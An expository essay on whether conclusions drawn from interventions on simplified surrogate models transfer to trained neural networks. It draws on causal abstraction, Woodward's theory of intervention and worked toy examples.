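# Drawing Conclusions About a Trained Neural Network from Interventions on a Surrogate Model

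## Surrogate models, interventions and the inference between them

A trained neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, often billions, that an automatic training procedure has adjusted. Nobody wrote down the rules it follows, and reading the numbers does not reveal them. Researchers who want to know how the network reaches its answers therefore often study a simpler model instead, such as a decision tree, a handful of equations or a pared-down copy of the network. This simpler model is called the surrogate model, and the network that the conclusions are about is called the target network.

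Suppose a language model completes "36+59=" with 95. A researcher builds a surrogate for it in which one variable, called a feature, is active whenever a number ending in 6 appears. When she sets that feature to zero, the surrogate no longer gives 95. She concludes that the language model relies on a representation of the final digit when it adds. She may well be right, but she changed only the surrogate. Transfer is the inference from the effect of a change in the surrogate to a corresponding effect of the corresponding change in the target network, here the language model. It requires premises that her experiment did not establish.

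### The network as a structural causal model

A network receives its input as a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The weights stay fixed after training. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations, and they change with each input. In a language model, the last layer produces a score, or logit, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

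Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network of this sort as a chain of equations:

H1 = f1(X),  H2 = f2(H1),  Y = f3(H2)

Here X is the input, H1 and H2 are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. Together the equations form a structural causal model, in which some variables (here only X) get their values from outside the model and each of the others is a function of the variables that feed into it. The equations are directional. H2 is computed from H1, so changing H1 changes H2, but changing H2 does not affect H1. The chain is also deterministic, so a given input and intervention always produce the same activations and output.

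An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and lets the rest of the system respond. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) explains that this amounts to replacing one function in the system's equations with a constant. Setting a variable H2 to a constant c is usually written do(H2 = c). Suppose a network computes H1 = 2X, H2 = H1 + 1 and Y = 3 × H2. For X = 4, H1 is 8, H2 is 9 and the output Y is 27. Replacing the second equation with H2 = 0 changes the output to 0 and leaves H1 at 8. Replacing only the first equation with H1 = 0 changes H2 to 1 and the output to 3. The philosopher James Woodward based an account of causation on this idea: one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second.

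### Ablation and patching

Much experimental work on networks uses one of two interventions. One is ablation, which removes a component's contribution, most simply by setting its activations to zero. But a component's activations may never be zero in normal operation, so McGrath and colleagues instead replaced them with the component's activations from 15 other prompts. They averaged the results across prompts because individual replacements gave noisy results.

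Activation patching moves a value from one run into another. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and the same sentence about Germany with "Berlin". The experimenter stores the activations from the France run, starts the Germany run, and overwrites one component with its stored value. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carried information that helps to produce the answer. Asiaee gives a common way to score the result. Let g be some measure of the behaviour, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Berlin". The recovery is then

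(g_patched − g_unpatched) / (g_original − g_unpatched),

cut off at 0 and 1. If g is 4 on the France run, −2 on the Germany run and 1 after the patch, the patch has recovered half of the behaviour.

An ablation can measure a total or a direct effect, depending on which variables the experimenter allows to change. The total effect is the change in output when everything downstream recomputes. The direct effect is the change when the experimenter holds all other variables at their original values. McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of removing an important component can be smaller than the direct effect, even though later layers lose their input as well. They tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated one attention layer (a layer that moves information between positions in the text), a later attention layer often increased its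 contribution. Other late layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model is small and old by present standards, but the difficulty does not depend on its size. A component can contribute substantially to the output of the intact network even if removing it changes that output little.

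### Three levels of causal claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into levels. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to claims about networks. Its running example is a chat model that refuses some requests.

At the level of association, a researcher records activations h together with the model's behaviour y and finds that h predicts refusal, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). This shows that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer helps produce it, because something earlier in the network could drive both the activations and the refusal. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that would not be evidence that the pond represents the word.

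At the level of intervention, she overwrites h with a value h̃ and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary refusal rate over a set of prompts. A difference shows that intervening on h changes refusal under the conditions she tested. It does not show that she has found the only mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to bypass the model's refusals).

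A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as whether the model would have refused a particular prompt, to which it gave a harmful answer, if h had been h̃. Averages are not enough to establish this. For example, an intervention that turns ten refusals into compliant answers and ten compliant answers into refusals changes twenty answers but leaves the refusal rate the same.

Evidence from a lower level does not in general settle a question at a higher one. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the reported evidence supports.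 That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some writers use loosely, so it reflects the papers' wording at least as much as their science.

Joshi and colleagues also hold that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a network's scores on one prompt. The computation is deterministic, so one can rerun the prompt with one activation overwritten and observe the new scores. Verification is harder when the variable is a concept such as "honesty" and nobody is sure which activations it comprises, or when the output is sampled text. A language model usually picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so a second run after an intervention may produce different text because of the new random draws as well as the intervention. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) address this in *Gumbel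 Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* by treating each chosen token as the one with the highest sum of a score and a random noise term. They infer noise values that fit the text the model produced, then regenerate the text with the same noise after the intervention. Their choice of noise model is an assumption, as they acknowledge, since two noise models can agree about every intervention and still differ about what would have happened in a given case.

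The researcher's counterfactual result is about one addition prompt in her surrogate, but she concludes that the language model relies on the final digit when it adds. This extends the result to many prompts and to a different system. She can test whether it holds for other sums by running more of them, but extending it from the surrogate to the language model is harder to justify.

### The premises of transfer

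Written out, her inference runs as follows.

1. In the surrogate, setting the variable S to the value s changes the output in a certain way.
2. S corresponds to some set of activations A in the target network.
3. That correspondence still holds when somebody changes S and A, at least for changes of this kind and size.
4. Therefore the corresponding change to A would change the target network's output in the same way.

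Running the surrogate shows only how the surrogate behaves. To claim that one of its variables corresponds to something in the target network, a researcher needs an alignment map, a rule that states which activations of the network go with which variable of the surrogate. Output agreement, a good match between the outputs of the two systems, does not provide one. A Stanford AI Lab post on explaining networks gives a small example. A network adds three numbers without error, and someone proposes that it adds the first two to get an intermediate sum, S1, and then adds the third. On the input 1, 3, 5, the proposed model has S1 = 4 and returns 9. Setting S1 to 9 makes it return 14. If some hidden unit plays the role of S1, then giving that unit the value it takes when the first two numbers are 4 and 5 should make the network return 14 too. Replacing a unit's value with its value from another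 input is called an interchange intervention. But the network could instead add the last two numbers first. It would still get every sum right and agree with the proposed model on every input, yet it might contain nothing that corresponds to S1.

Even a correct alignment map can fail under intervention, as a toy model of self-repair used by McGrath and colleagues shows. A network copies its input u into a variable x and outputs x plus a backup term. The backup is zero when x equals u and takes the value u otherwise. Suppose a surrogate also copies u into x but outputs only x. On every input, the two systems have the same value of x and give the same output, so observing them without intervening cannot reveal how they differ. But if u = 7 and x is set to 0 in both, the surrogate returns 0 and the network returns 7. Output agreement and the match between the variables are perfect, but interventional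 agreement (how closely the effects of corresponding interventions match) is absent. The relationship between x and the output lacks invariance in the network, meaning that it does not continue to hold when an intervention changes x.

The toy model also shows that "relies on" is a poor way to state the conclusion. The network normally gets its output from x but can also do without it, and "relies on" leaves unclear which of these facts the researcher means. Joshi and colleagues similarly point out that a patching experiment which shows that a component can shift the behaviour does not show whether other components could do so equally well. It is safer to state the change, the inputs and the expected effect, for instance that overwriting these activations on this prompt would stop the model from answering 95, because this can be checked on the network.

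### Five kinds of surrogate

How hard the correspondence is to establish depends on how the surrogate came about.

- A model fitted to outputs comes from querying the network on many inputs and training something simple, such as a decision tree or a linear formula, to give the same answers. LIME, a widely used method of this kind, considers only inputs and outputs, so the surrogate's inner variables have no particular counterpart in the network.
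- Idealised equations describe a network under simplifying assumptions, such as infinitely wide layers or layers without nonlinear functions. A theorist can solve them or derive what would follow from a change, and the open question is how far a real network behaves like the ideal one.
- A replacement layer takes the place of part of the network and leaves the rest as it was. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this with transcoders, which are sparse layers trained to predict a layer's output from its input, and their largest surrogate for an 18-layer language model gave the same most likely next token on 50% of a varied set of test prompts.
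- An extracted circuit is a piece of the network itself, which Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, describe as a minimal computational subgraph responsible for a behaviour. Its parts are parts of the target network, so there is no doubt about what they correspond to, but cutting away everything around them may change what they do.
- A separately trained sparse model is a second network, trained with most of its weights at zero so that people can follow its computation. It shares no parts with the dense network it stands in for, and researchers have to build the link between the two.

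A hand-written procedure, like the one for adding three numbers, can also serve as a surrogate, in which case the researcher supplies the hypothesis.

### Why researchers do not just edit the network

A surrogate may still be useful even though the target network is open to direct experiment, because direct access doesn't reveal what the network's variables mean. McGrath and colleagues observe that the situation is almost the reverse of that in other sciences. The network experimenter knows the complete causal model, including every parameter, can read every variable at once, and can intervene as often as she likes. A biologist has no comparable knowledge or access. But the network experimenter can overwrite activation number 2,017 in layer 12 exactly without being able to describe what she has changed.

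Studying single neurons more closely helps only a little. Millière and Buckner describe that one neuron often carries information about several unrelated properties, and that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Ablating such a neuron damages several things at once. According to the Stanford AI Lab's post, one can also walk through the network's arithmetic at any level of detail, but the result does not answer the questions people ask, such as whether a model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy.

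A surrogate offers variables that a person can name. Ameisen and colleagues treat their replacement model as a proxy for the original and warn that it may use different mechanisms, so they tested the changes it suggested in the original network. In one case, they studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36+59. Their surrogate contained features for numbers ending in 6. They reversed the sign of these features, rather than setting them to zero as the researcher at the start did, and fed the altered contribution into Claude. The model then answered 98 with confidence. The tens digit stayed the same and the final digit changed, which supports the claim that Claude handles the two along separate paths. Another intervention counts against reading the 8 as the last digit of 9+9, with a second 9 replacing the missing 6. By the same logic, suppressing the features for numbers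 ending in 9 should have produced 92, from 6+6, but the model answered 91.

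## Changing the network and changing a variable in a description of it

Ameisen and colleagues found evidence against the last-digit reading only because they altered Claude's own activations. But even a change to the system itself can mislead if it is badly made. Philosophers of science had worked out conditions for a good intervention before anyone applied them to neural networks.

### Woodward's conditions for an intervention

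Several philosophers before Woodward based theories of causation on manipulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* notes. The hard part is to say which manipulations count. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, approaches this problem through a drug trial in which doctors give a drug to some patients and withhold it from others. The trial fails to show what the drug does if the treated patients were healthier to begin with, since they may recover faster for that reason, or if they know they are getting the drug, since hope alone may help them.

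Woodward derives four conditions. Suppose that an intervention I changes a variable X in order to test whether X affects Y.

1. I changes the value of X, and nothing else contributes to that change.
2. The claim under test predicts that this change in X will change Y.
3. I affects Y, if at all, only through X. It must not act on Y directly, change Y's other causes or alter how those causes work. It may change variables that lie between X and Y.
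4. I does not correlate with other causes of Y, apart from those between X and Y.

The allowance in the third condition covers a drug that cures people by killing bacteria. Giving the drug changes the number of bacteria, which also affects recovery, but this doesn't invalidate the trial because the bacteria lie on the path from the drug to the cure.

Woodward's other example is a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and also brings a storm, so the reading predicts the storm. Suppose somebody picks readings with a random number generator and nails the dial in place at each one in turn. Storms occur as before. The nail stops the air pressure from affecting the reading, much as overwriting an activation stops the layer that normally computes it from determining its value.

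The conditions don't mention people, so a natural process can count as an intervention. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, adds that an intervention need not be physically possible, but it must make sense. Woodward doubts that anyone has a coherent idea of changing a raven into a trout, and without such an idea there is no intervention to discuss. Similarly, anyone who proposes to change a language model's "honesty" needs to explain what would be different about the model afterwards.

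### Invariance and its range

On Woodward's view, an explanation answers what-if-things-had-been-different questions. For example, heating a gas in a rigid container raises the gas's pressure. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, implies this increase and also gives the pressure the gas would have had at another temperature or in a larger container. We can use the law to answer these questions because it is invariant under interventions on the temperature or the volume.

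Staying true while other things change is a much weaker property. Woodward's example is the statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes. The statement would still be true if Mars were somewhere else, but we can't use it to change anything, because putting a penny into the pocket would not turn the penny into a dime.

The statement "If the barometer reading were falling, a storm would be coming" is true in one sense, because a falling reading normally reflects falling pressure. But "If somebody forced the reading down, a storm would come" is false. Woodward calls a counterfactual active when an intervention makes its if-clause true, and he claims that only invariant generalisations support active counterfactuals. A surrogate that matches a network on every ordinary input supports counterfactuals like the first one about the network, but a researcher who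 wants to predict the effect of overwriting an activation needs an active counterfactual.

A generalisation can be useful even if it fails under some interventions. Woodward considers an equation that predicts a plant's height from the water and fertiliser it receives. The equation may hold for modest changes in either but fail for much larger increases, or if the plant is heated to 1,000 °C. Within the range where it holds, the equation can explain the plant's height, even if nobody knows exactly where that range ends. Invariance is therefore a matter of degree. Similarly, a claim that some feature raises the score of "95" may hold for small changes in the feature and fail for large ones.

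Two sets of equations can also fit the same observations and differ in their invariance. In a simplified version of Woodward's example, one model is

P = 2U,  Q = 3P + V

and the other is

P = 2U,  Q = 6U + V.

Without an intervention, the two models always give the same values. For example, with U = 1 and V = 1, both give P = 2 and Q = 7. But setting P to 0 changes Q to 1 in the first model and leaves it at 7 in the second.

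Woodward adds a test for the coefficients. In a correct model, each coefficient should stand for a separate mechanism, so it should be possible to change one without changing the others. Suppose the first model is correct and something changes its 2 into a 4. The second model can stay accurate only if both its 2 and its 6 change, the 6 to 12. A surrogate fitted to a network's outputs may have the same problem as the second model. Its predictions can be right even though each of its coefficients mixes several of the network's weights, and then changing one coefficient corresponds to no simple change in the network.

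### Varying the length of a pendulum on paper

The period T of a simple pendulum, the time of one full swing, depends on its length L and on the strength of gravity g:

T = 2π√(L/g)

With g at 9.81 metres per second squared, the standard formula gives a pendulum one metre long a period of about 2 seconds. Changing the length in the formula to 4 metres gives a period of about 4 seconds. This is a conceptual manipulation, in which one changes a variable in a description and derives what would follow. Lengthening the string of an actual pendulum and timing its swing would be a physical manipulation.

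The pendulum equation can also be solved for length, giving L = gT²/4π². Substituting 4 seconds for T gives a length of about 4 metres. *Some Explanatory Issues with Woodward's Notion of Intervention*, a 2023 article, argues from this case that a conceptual or mathematical variation can replace the notion of an intervention, and concludes that the relationship between length and period is symmetrical.

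That is true of the equation, and the article considers the variables only within an ideal model, but it is not true of pendulums. As Emmerson (2021) notes in *A Defence of Manipulationist Noncausal Explanation*, one can change a pendulum's period by lengthening it, but one cannot lengthen it by changing its period. If the one-metre pendulum were taken to the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, its period would become about 4.9 seconds and its length would still be one metre. Putting the new period into the reversed equation, with g at its value on Earth, would give a length of about 6 metres. The equation relates three quantities but does not specify which of them respond when one is changed. It also holds only for small swings. A pendulum released from horizontal has a period about 18% longer than the formula predicts, and varying L in the equation would not reveal this.

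### Explanations that cite no causes

Some explanations seem not to involve causes. In 1736 Königsberg had four parts joined by seven bridges, and nobody could find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. The mathematician Leonhard Euler showed why. A walker who passes through a part of town uses two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave, so only the parts where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg all four parts had an odd number, since one had five and the others had three each. With one bridge fewer, only two parts would have had an odd number, and the walk would have been possible.

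Reutlinger, in *Does the Counterfactual Theory of Explanation Apply to Non-Causal Explanations in Metaphysics?*, holds that this explains for the same reason that the gas law does. He sets three conditions, none of which mentions interventions. The explanation's statements must be at least approximately true or well confirmed. Together they must imply the fact being explained or give it a probability. The general statements among them must support at least one counterfactual on which the fact, or its probability, would have been different if the particular conditions had been different. Woodward (2018), in *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, similarly explores keeping the what-if questions without requiring that the answers describe the results of interventions. He also considers admitting generalisations that hold for mathematical or conceptual reasons, and even giving up the what-if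 questions where the point of an explanation is that some factor makes no difference. Saatsi and Pexton (2013), in *Reassessing Woodward's account of explanation*, had already argued that the causal side of his account may be dispensable when explaining a regularity, using Kleiber's law about metabolic rate and body mass as their example.

An account of explanation that drops interventions needs another way to establish which variable explains the other. Interventions distinguished the air pressure, which explains the storm, from the barometer reading, which does not. Emmerson reports the objection that Reutlinger's conditions allow explanations to run both ways. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) sets out a reply from Baron and colleagues (2020) and Jansson and Saatsi (2019). They argue that the value of the explaining variable determines the value of the explained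 one, but usually not the reverse. For example, a network's input determines its output, but many inputs could have produced that output.

Buijsman doubts that this works for networks. Some methods search for the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output, such as the smallest rise in income that would get a refused loan approved. Given a definition of "smallest", such a method can return a single answer. "If the loan had been approved, the income would have been 2,000 higher" is then as definite as a statement that goes from income to approval. So definiteness cannot be what makes the input explain the output.

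Emmerson instead keeps interventions but rejects "intervention puritanism", his name for the view that they pick out only causal relations. He calls his own view "intervention liberalism". For example, when Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow. His death did not cause her widowhood in any ordinary sense, since no influence had to travel to wherever she was. Yet if his friend Crito had knocked the hemlock out of his hand, she would not have been a widow, and nobody could have saved Socrates by first changing her marital status. Emmerson limits his case to physically possible interventions.

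His other example is closer to networks. The mimosa plant folds its leaves when touched, and the folding consists in the collapse of tissue in certain cells. A chemical that keeps those cells from collapsing stops the leaves from folding, but nobody can change the folding without changing the cells. Similarly, a feature that a network spreads over many neurons consists in their activations, so the activations don't cause the feature's value, and an experimenter can set the feature only by setting them. On Emmerson's view this can still be a proper intervention, but his view doesn't specify which settings of the neurons amount to which value of the feature. That is a question for the alignment map and for the theory of causal abstraction, which states when a simpler causal model fits a more detailed one.

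### Whether a network is a mathematical object

Buijsman applies the non-causal account to machine learning as a whole. He disagrees with Erasmus and colleagues (2021), who discuss a network that examines mammograms. In a passage Buijsman quotes, they describe each layer's operations as causal processes and the signals between nodes and layers as causal interactions. He replies that a machine learning system is an abstract, mathematical object, so strictly speaking there are no causes inside it, though there are causes inside the computer that runs it.

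His first argument is that textbooks define such a system as a function fitted to data, and that people who ask for an explanation want to understand this function. That seems weak on its own, since physicists also describe orbits with functions, and this doesn't make planets abstract. His second argument, about software in general, is better. A program can run on many machines, so it is not identical with any of them, and it sets a standard that a machine can fail to meet. If a computer departs from its program, the computer is wrong, whereas an astronomer's equation is wrong if a planet departs from it. This standard covers less for a trained network than for ordinary software, because a machine can fail to compute what the weights imply, but nobody wrote down what the weights were supposed to do.

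Buijsman keeps nearly all of the practical framework. Outputs still depend on inputs and internal values, and the function still depends on the training data. He removes the word "cause" from Woodward's conditions and finds that a change to an input, a data set or an internal part of the algorithm can meet them, because one can set the value independently of what normally determines it and knows the route by which it affects the output.

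But if the network simply is a function, statements about its internal values become puzzling. Take again the small network with H1 = 2X, H2 = H1 + 1 and Y = 3 × H2. When X is 4, H2 is 9 by arithmetic, so "if H2 had been 0" seems to suppose something impossible. For such counterfactuals, Buijsman draws on Baron and colleagues, who allow impossible worlds as well as possible ones. On their account, "if A had held, B would have held" is true when some world in which A and B both hold is more similar to the actual world than any world in which A holds and B does not.

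It is hard to say which impossible world is most similar to ours, but we need not do so for networks, because replacing H2 = H1 + 1 with H2 = 0 gives another possible function. Statements about a different input are even easier to check, since we can run the function on that input. Buijsman himself notes that running the system is usually the simplest way to settle such questions.

Running the network settles these questions only if the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly, because otherwise the machine's answers may differ from the abstract system's. Buijsman takes this condition as a reason to treat the two as different things, and he is right that they differ, because a run can go wrong in ways that a function cannot. But the explanation sometimes lies in the machine rather than the function, as when a memory fault makes the mammogram network report a tumour that isn't there.

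The proviso is also incomplete. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two machines that add the same products in different orders can therefore produce slightly different activations even when both work correctly, and when two tokens have almost equal scores, this may change which one scores higher. One could build the rounding into the function, but then the function would depend on the machine.

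Buijsman also relies on causes to some extent. To account for why inputs explain outputs and not the other way round, he appeals to the order in which any implementation must carry out the steps, and he is willing to base this on the direction of causation in the machine. The two sides therefore seem to me to be describing different things, both real. Erasmus and colleagues describe a run of the network, in which a stored value is a physical state that affects later states. Buijsman describes the function that the run computes. A researcher who overwrites an activation and watches the output is dealing with a run, so causal language suits her work. Neither view makes it easier to transfer conclusions from a surrogate to the network. If networks are mathematical objects, so are surrogates, but they are different objects, and a truth about one still has to be shown to hold for the other.

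### Three acts of manipulation

Research papers may use "intervention" to mean overwriting an activation in the running network, setting a variable in a running surrogate, or altering an equation on paper.

Suppose a researcher fits a surrogate to the outputs of the small network. The surrogate computes S = 6X and then Y = S + 3, and it gives the same output as the network for every input. When X is 4, for example, both give 27. She assumes that S corresponds to H2, since each is the last value before the output. She sets S to 0 in the surrogate and gets 3, which she could also have worked out on paper as 0 + 3. But when she overwrites H2 with 0 in the running network, the output is 0. Her alignment was wrong because S behaves like three times H1, and setting H1 to 0 in the network does give 3.

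When she set S in the running surrogate, she physically changed a number in a computer's memory. This was a real intervention on the surrogate and could meet all of Woodward's conditions. It was a conceptual manipulation of the network, however, because she changed a variable in a description of the network and not the network itself. Using a computer does not make it an intervention on the network, just as pressing a calculator's keys to find the period of a four-metre pendulum does not affect the pendulum.

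Changing a variable in a surrogate and running it shows what the surrogate implies. The result is evidence about the network only together with other evidence that the two correspond under such changes. This is easy to forget because running a surrogate feels like an experiment. The result can even be surprising, because a surrogate with thousands of variables has consequences that nobody could foresee. Some surrogates contain layers of the network itself. Running one of these shows how those layers respond to the inputs the surrogate gives them, but not what inputs the replaced parts would have given them.

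The equations of the network itself are known completely, so substituting H2 = 0 into Y = 3 × H2 gives 0, just as the run did. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, calculating a single token by hand would take more than 400 years at one arithmetical operation a second and roughly two operations per parameter. A computer that does this calculation with the real weights, in the real order and with one value replaced is running the network with an activation overwritten. The calculation and the experiment therefore give the same result, apart from rounding, faults and the random choice of tokens. For a pendulum, the two always differ because its equation leaves out the air and the size of the swing, and they also differ when the equations idealise a network.

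The network's own equations are also unusually invariant. The last layer multiplies H2 by 3 whatever value someone gives H2, including values that no input would produce. Broader statements about the network, such as "this feature makes the model output 95", are not guaranteed to hold in this way, because they summarise the effect of many equations over the inputs that someone happened to try.

Some conclusions about networks can be proved without experiments, though claims about what a particular component does in a particular network never can. Buijsman mentions a theorem about fairness, and a small calculation shows how such a result works. Suppose that 50% of one group of loan applicants and 20% of another would repay, and that in both groups a network approves 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not. It then approves 50% of the first group and 26% of the second. As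 long as the groups differ in the share who would repay, a network that has the same two approval rates in both groups can approve equal shares of each group only if those two rates are equal. This holds for every possible classifier, so overwriting an activation could not change it.

### Whether attention weights allow a clean intervention

A change made to the network itself can still fail to meet Woodward's conditions. The case philosophers have examined most closely is that of attention weights. In many text classifiers of the late 2010s, a layer near the end gave each word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passed on the weighted average of the words' representations. Researchers often displayed these weights as a heatmap and took it to show which words had mattered.

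In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) discuss two 2019 studies that tested this reading. Jain and Wallace found that they could sometimes scramble the weights at random without loss of performance. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output unchanged. Serrano and Smith set weights to zero and in some cases could remove more than 90% of them without affecting performance. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that some of the tasks were too easy to need attention, since equal weights for every word did just as well. They also objected to changing the weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. When they trained the alternative weights together with the other layers, they could alter the weights much less without changing the output.

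Grimsley and colleagues argue that attention cannot give causal explanations. They read Woodward as saying that a causal explanation requires surgical interventions, which change one variable and hold the others constant. The network computes its attention weights from earlier layers, so they count those layers as part of the system, and the experiments held only some of its variables fixed. They conclude that manipulating attention weights cannot meet Woodward's conditions, and that researchers should look to non-causal explanations, such as mathematical ones.

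I think this argument would also rule out legitimate interventions. To illustrate a system that doesn't allow surgical interventions, Grimsley and colleagues draw a diagram in which one variable affects another only through intermediate ones, and point out that holding the intermediates constant removes the effect. But Woodward's third condition allows variables on the path to change, like the bacteria in the drug trial. The weights normally depend on earlier layers, but an intervention can break that dependence, just as the nail breaks the barometer reading's dependence on air pressure. Overwriting the whole set of weights while leaving the earlier layers unchanged looks like a legitimate intervention.

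Surgery does fail for a single attention weight. Suppose that three words have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An experimenter who sets the first to 0 and rescales the others to add up to 1 gets 0, 0.67 and 0.33. If the output changes, the cause may be the loss of the first word or the extra weight on the other two, so the intervention violates the third condition by changing other causes of the output. She could meet that condition by leaving the others at 0.2 and 0.1, but the weights would then add up to only 0.3, and later layers would receive a much weaker signal than any they received in training. She would be testing the network outside its usual range. She can avoid both problems by treating all the weights as one variable. The experiment then shows what the network does under a different distribution of attention, which is less than the heatmap seemed to show about each word.

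## When an intervention on the surrogate matches one on the network

Clean interventions on the network and the surrogate can still have different effects. Drawing conclusions about the network from the surrogate therefore requires a condition that relates the two, and the theory of causal abstraction provides one.

### Intervening and translating in either order

In the small network with H2 = H1 + 1 and Y = 3 × H2, the variable S of the surrogate Y = S + 3 behaved like three times H1. For any value c, overwriting H1 with c in the network and setting S to 3c in the surrogate makes both output 3c + 3. If a researcher takes S to equal H2 instead, overwriting both with c gives 3c in the network and c + 3 in the surrogate, which are equal only when c is 1.5.

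Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, state the condition in general. An alignment map τ turns a complete list of the network's values into a complete list of the surrogate's values. A companion rule ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the surrogate. The surrogate abstracts the network if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

τ(the network's values after I) = the surrogate's values after ω(I).

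Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the surrogate. When this condition holds, conclusions transfer from the surrogate to the network by deduction. But it holds only for the interventions that ω covers, so a claim of abstraction should always list them, just as a claim of invariance should state its range.

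Most work on networks uses constructive abstraction, a version that Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern introduced in 2019. It sorts the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the surrogate, and leaves out any that have no counterpart there. A function for each group maps the group's activations to values of the corresponding surrogate variable. In the version that Geiger and colleagues use, ω covers only interventions that overwrite whole groups. If a surrogate variable corresponds to forty neurons, the surrogate doesn't predict the effect of overwriting only twenty of them.

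Geiger and colleagues illustrate abstraction with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. Its three hidden units compute x1 − x2, x2 − x1 and x1 + x2, with any negative result replaced by 0, and the output is half of their total. For inputs 7 and 3, the hidden units have values 4, 0 and 10, so the output is 7. The paper simplifies this network in steps to a surrogate with one yes-or-no variable, which is "yes" when x1 is at least as large as x2. The surrogate outputs x1 if the variable is "yes" and x2 if it is "no".

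The result fails the test, although the paper presents it as a constructive abstraction. If we keep the inputs at 7 and 3 but overwrite the two difference units with their values for 2 and 5, which are 0 and 3, the network outputs half of 0 + 3 + 10, or 6.5. The corresponding intervention on the surrogate changes its variable to "no", and the surrogate outputs 3. The outputs differ because the network's output depends on the size of the difference, while the surrogate keeps only its sign. A surrogate that kept both differences as numbers would also have given 6.5.

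### Interchange intervention accuracy

To use the condition, a researcher has to know which activations correspond to a given value of a surrogate's variable. With interchange interventions, she doesn't need to know this in advance. She runs both systems on one input, the base, but sets the surrogate's variable and the neurons aligned with it to the values they take on another input, the source. She treats those neurons' activations on the source as matching the variable's value on the source, so she only has to decide which neurons go with which variable and how the two systems' inputs and outputs correspond.

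Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turn this into a score. Let N(b, s) be the network's output on base b with the aligned neurons set to their values on source s, and let M(b, s) be the surrogate's output after the matching change. With n possible inputs, the interchange intervention accuracy is

IIA = (1/n²) × Σ 1[N(b, s) = M(b, s)],

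where the sum runs over all pairs of b and s, and the bracket counts 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. For a language model n is enormous, so researchers score a random sample of pairs.

When base and source are the same input, the intervention changes nothing, so the score measures only whether the two systems' outputs agree. The other pairs test more, but still less than the general condition requires, because they compare only the outputs, not the variables in between, and use only activations that some input produces. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of Claude's features for numbers ending in 6, they probably created activations that no prompt produces, and a perfect score would not have guaranteed anything about the result.

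### An AND surrogate tested on every pair

In an example small enough to check completely, the surrogate computes p AND q, where p and q are each 0 or 1. It copies p into V1 and q into V2, and outputs 1 if both are 1. The network has two hidden units, h1 and h2, each equal to (p + q)/2, and outputs 1 when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.5. This sum is 0 for the input (0,0), 1 for (1,0) and (0,1), and 2 for (1,1), so the network computes p AND q correctly on all four inputs.

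Suppose we align h1 with V1. With base (0,1) and source (1,0), V1 takes the value 1 from the source and V2 keeps the value 1 from the base, so the surrogate outputs 1. In the network, h1 takes the value 0.5 from the source and h2 keeps the value 0.5 from the base. The two values add up to 1, and the network outputs 0. The table gives the results for all 16 pairs, with the surrogate's output before the network's.

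| | Source (0,0) | Source (0,1) | Source (1,0) | Source (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0,0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Base (0,1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Base (1,0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Base (1,1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two systems agree on 13 of the 16 pairs, so the accuracy is 81.25%. A network that always output 0 would have scored almost as well, at 75%, because the surrogate outputs 0 on 12 of the pairs.

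Aligning V1 with h2 instead of h1 gives the same score, because the two units are always equal. No other choice does better, because the inputs (1,0) and (0,1) both produce h1 = h2 = 0.5, but V1 is 1 on one of these inputs and 0 on the other, so no rule can determine V1 from the activations.

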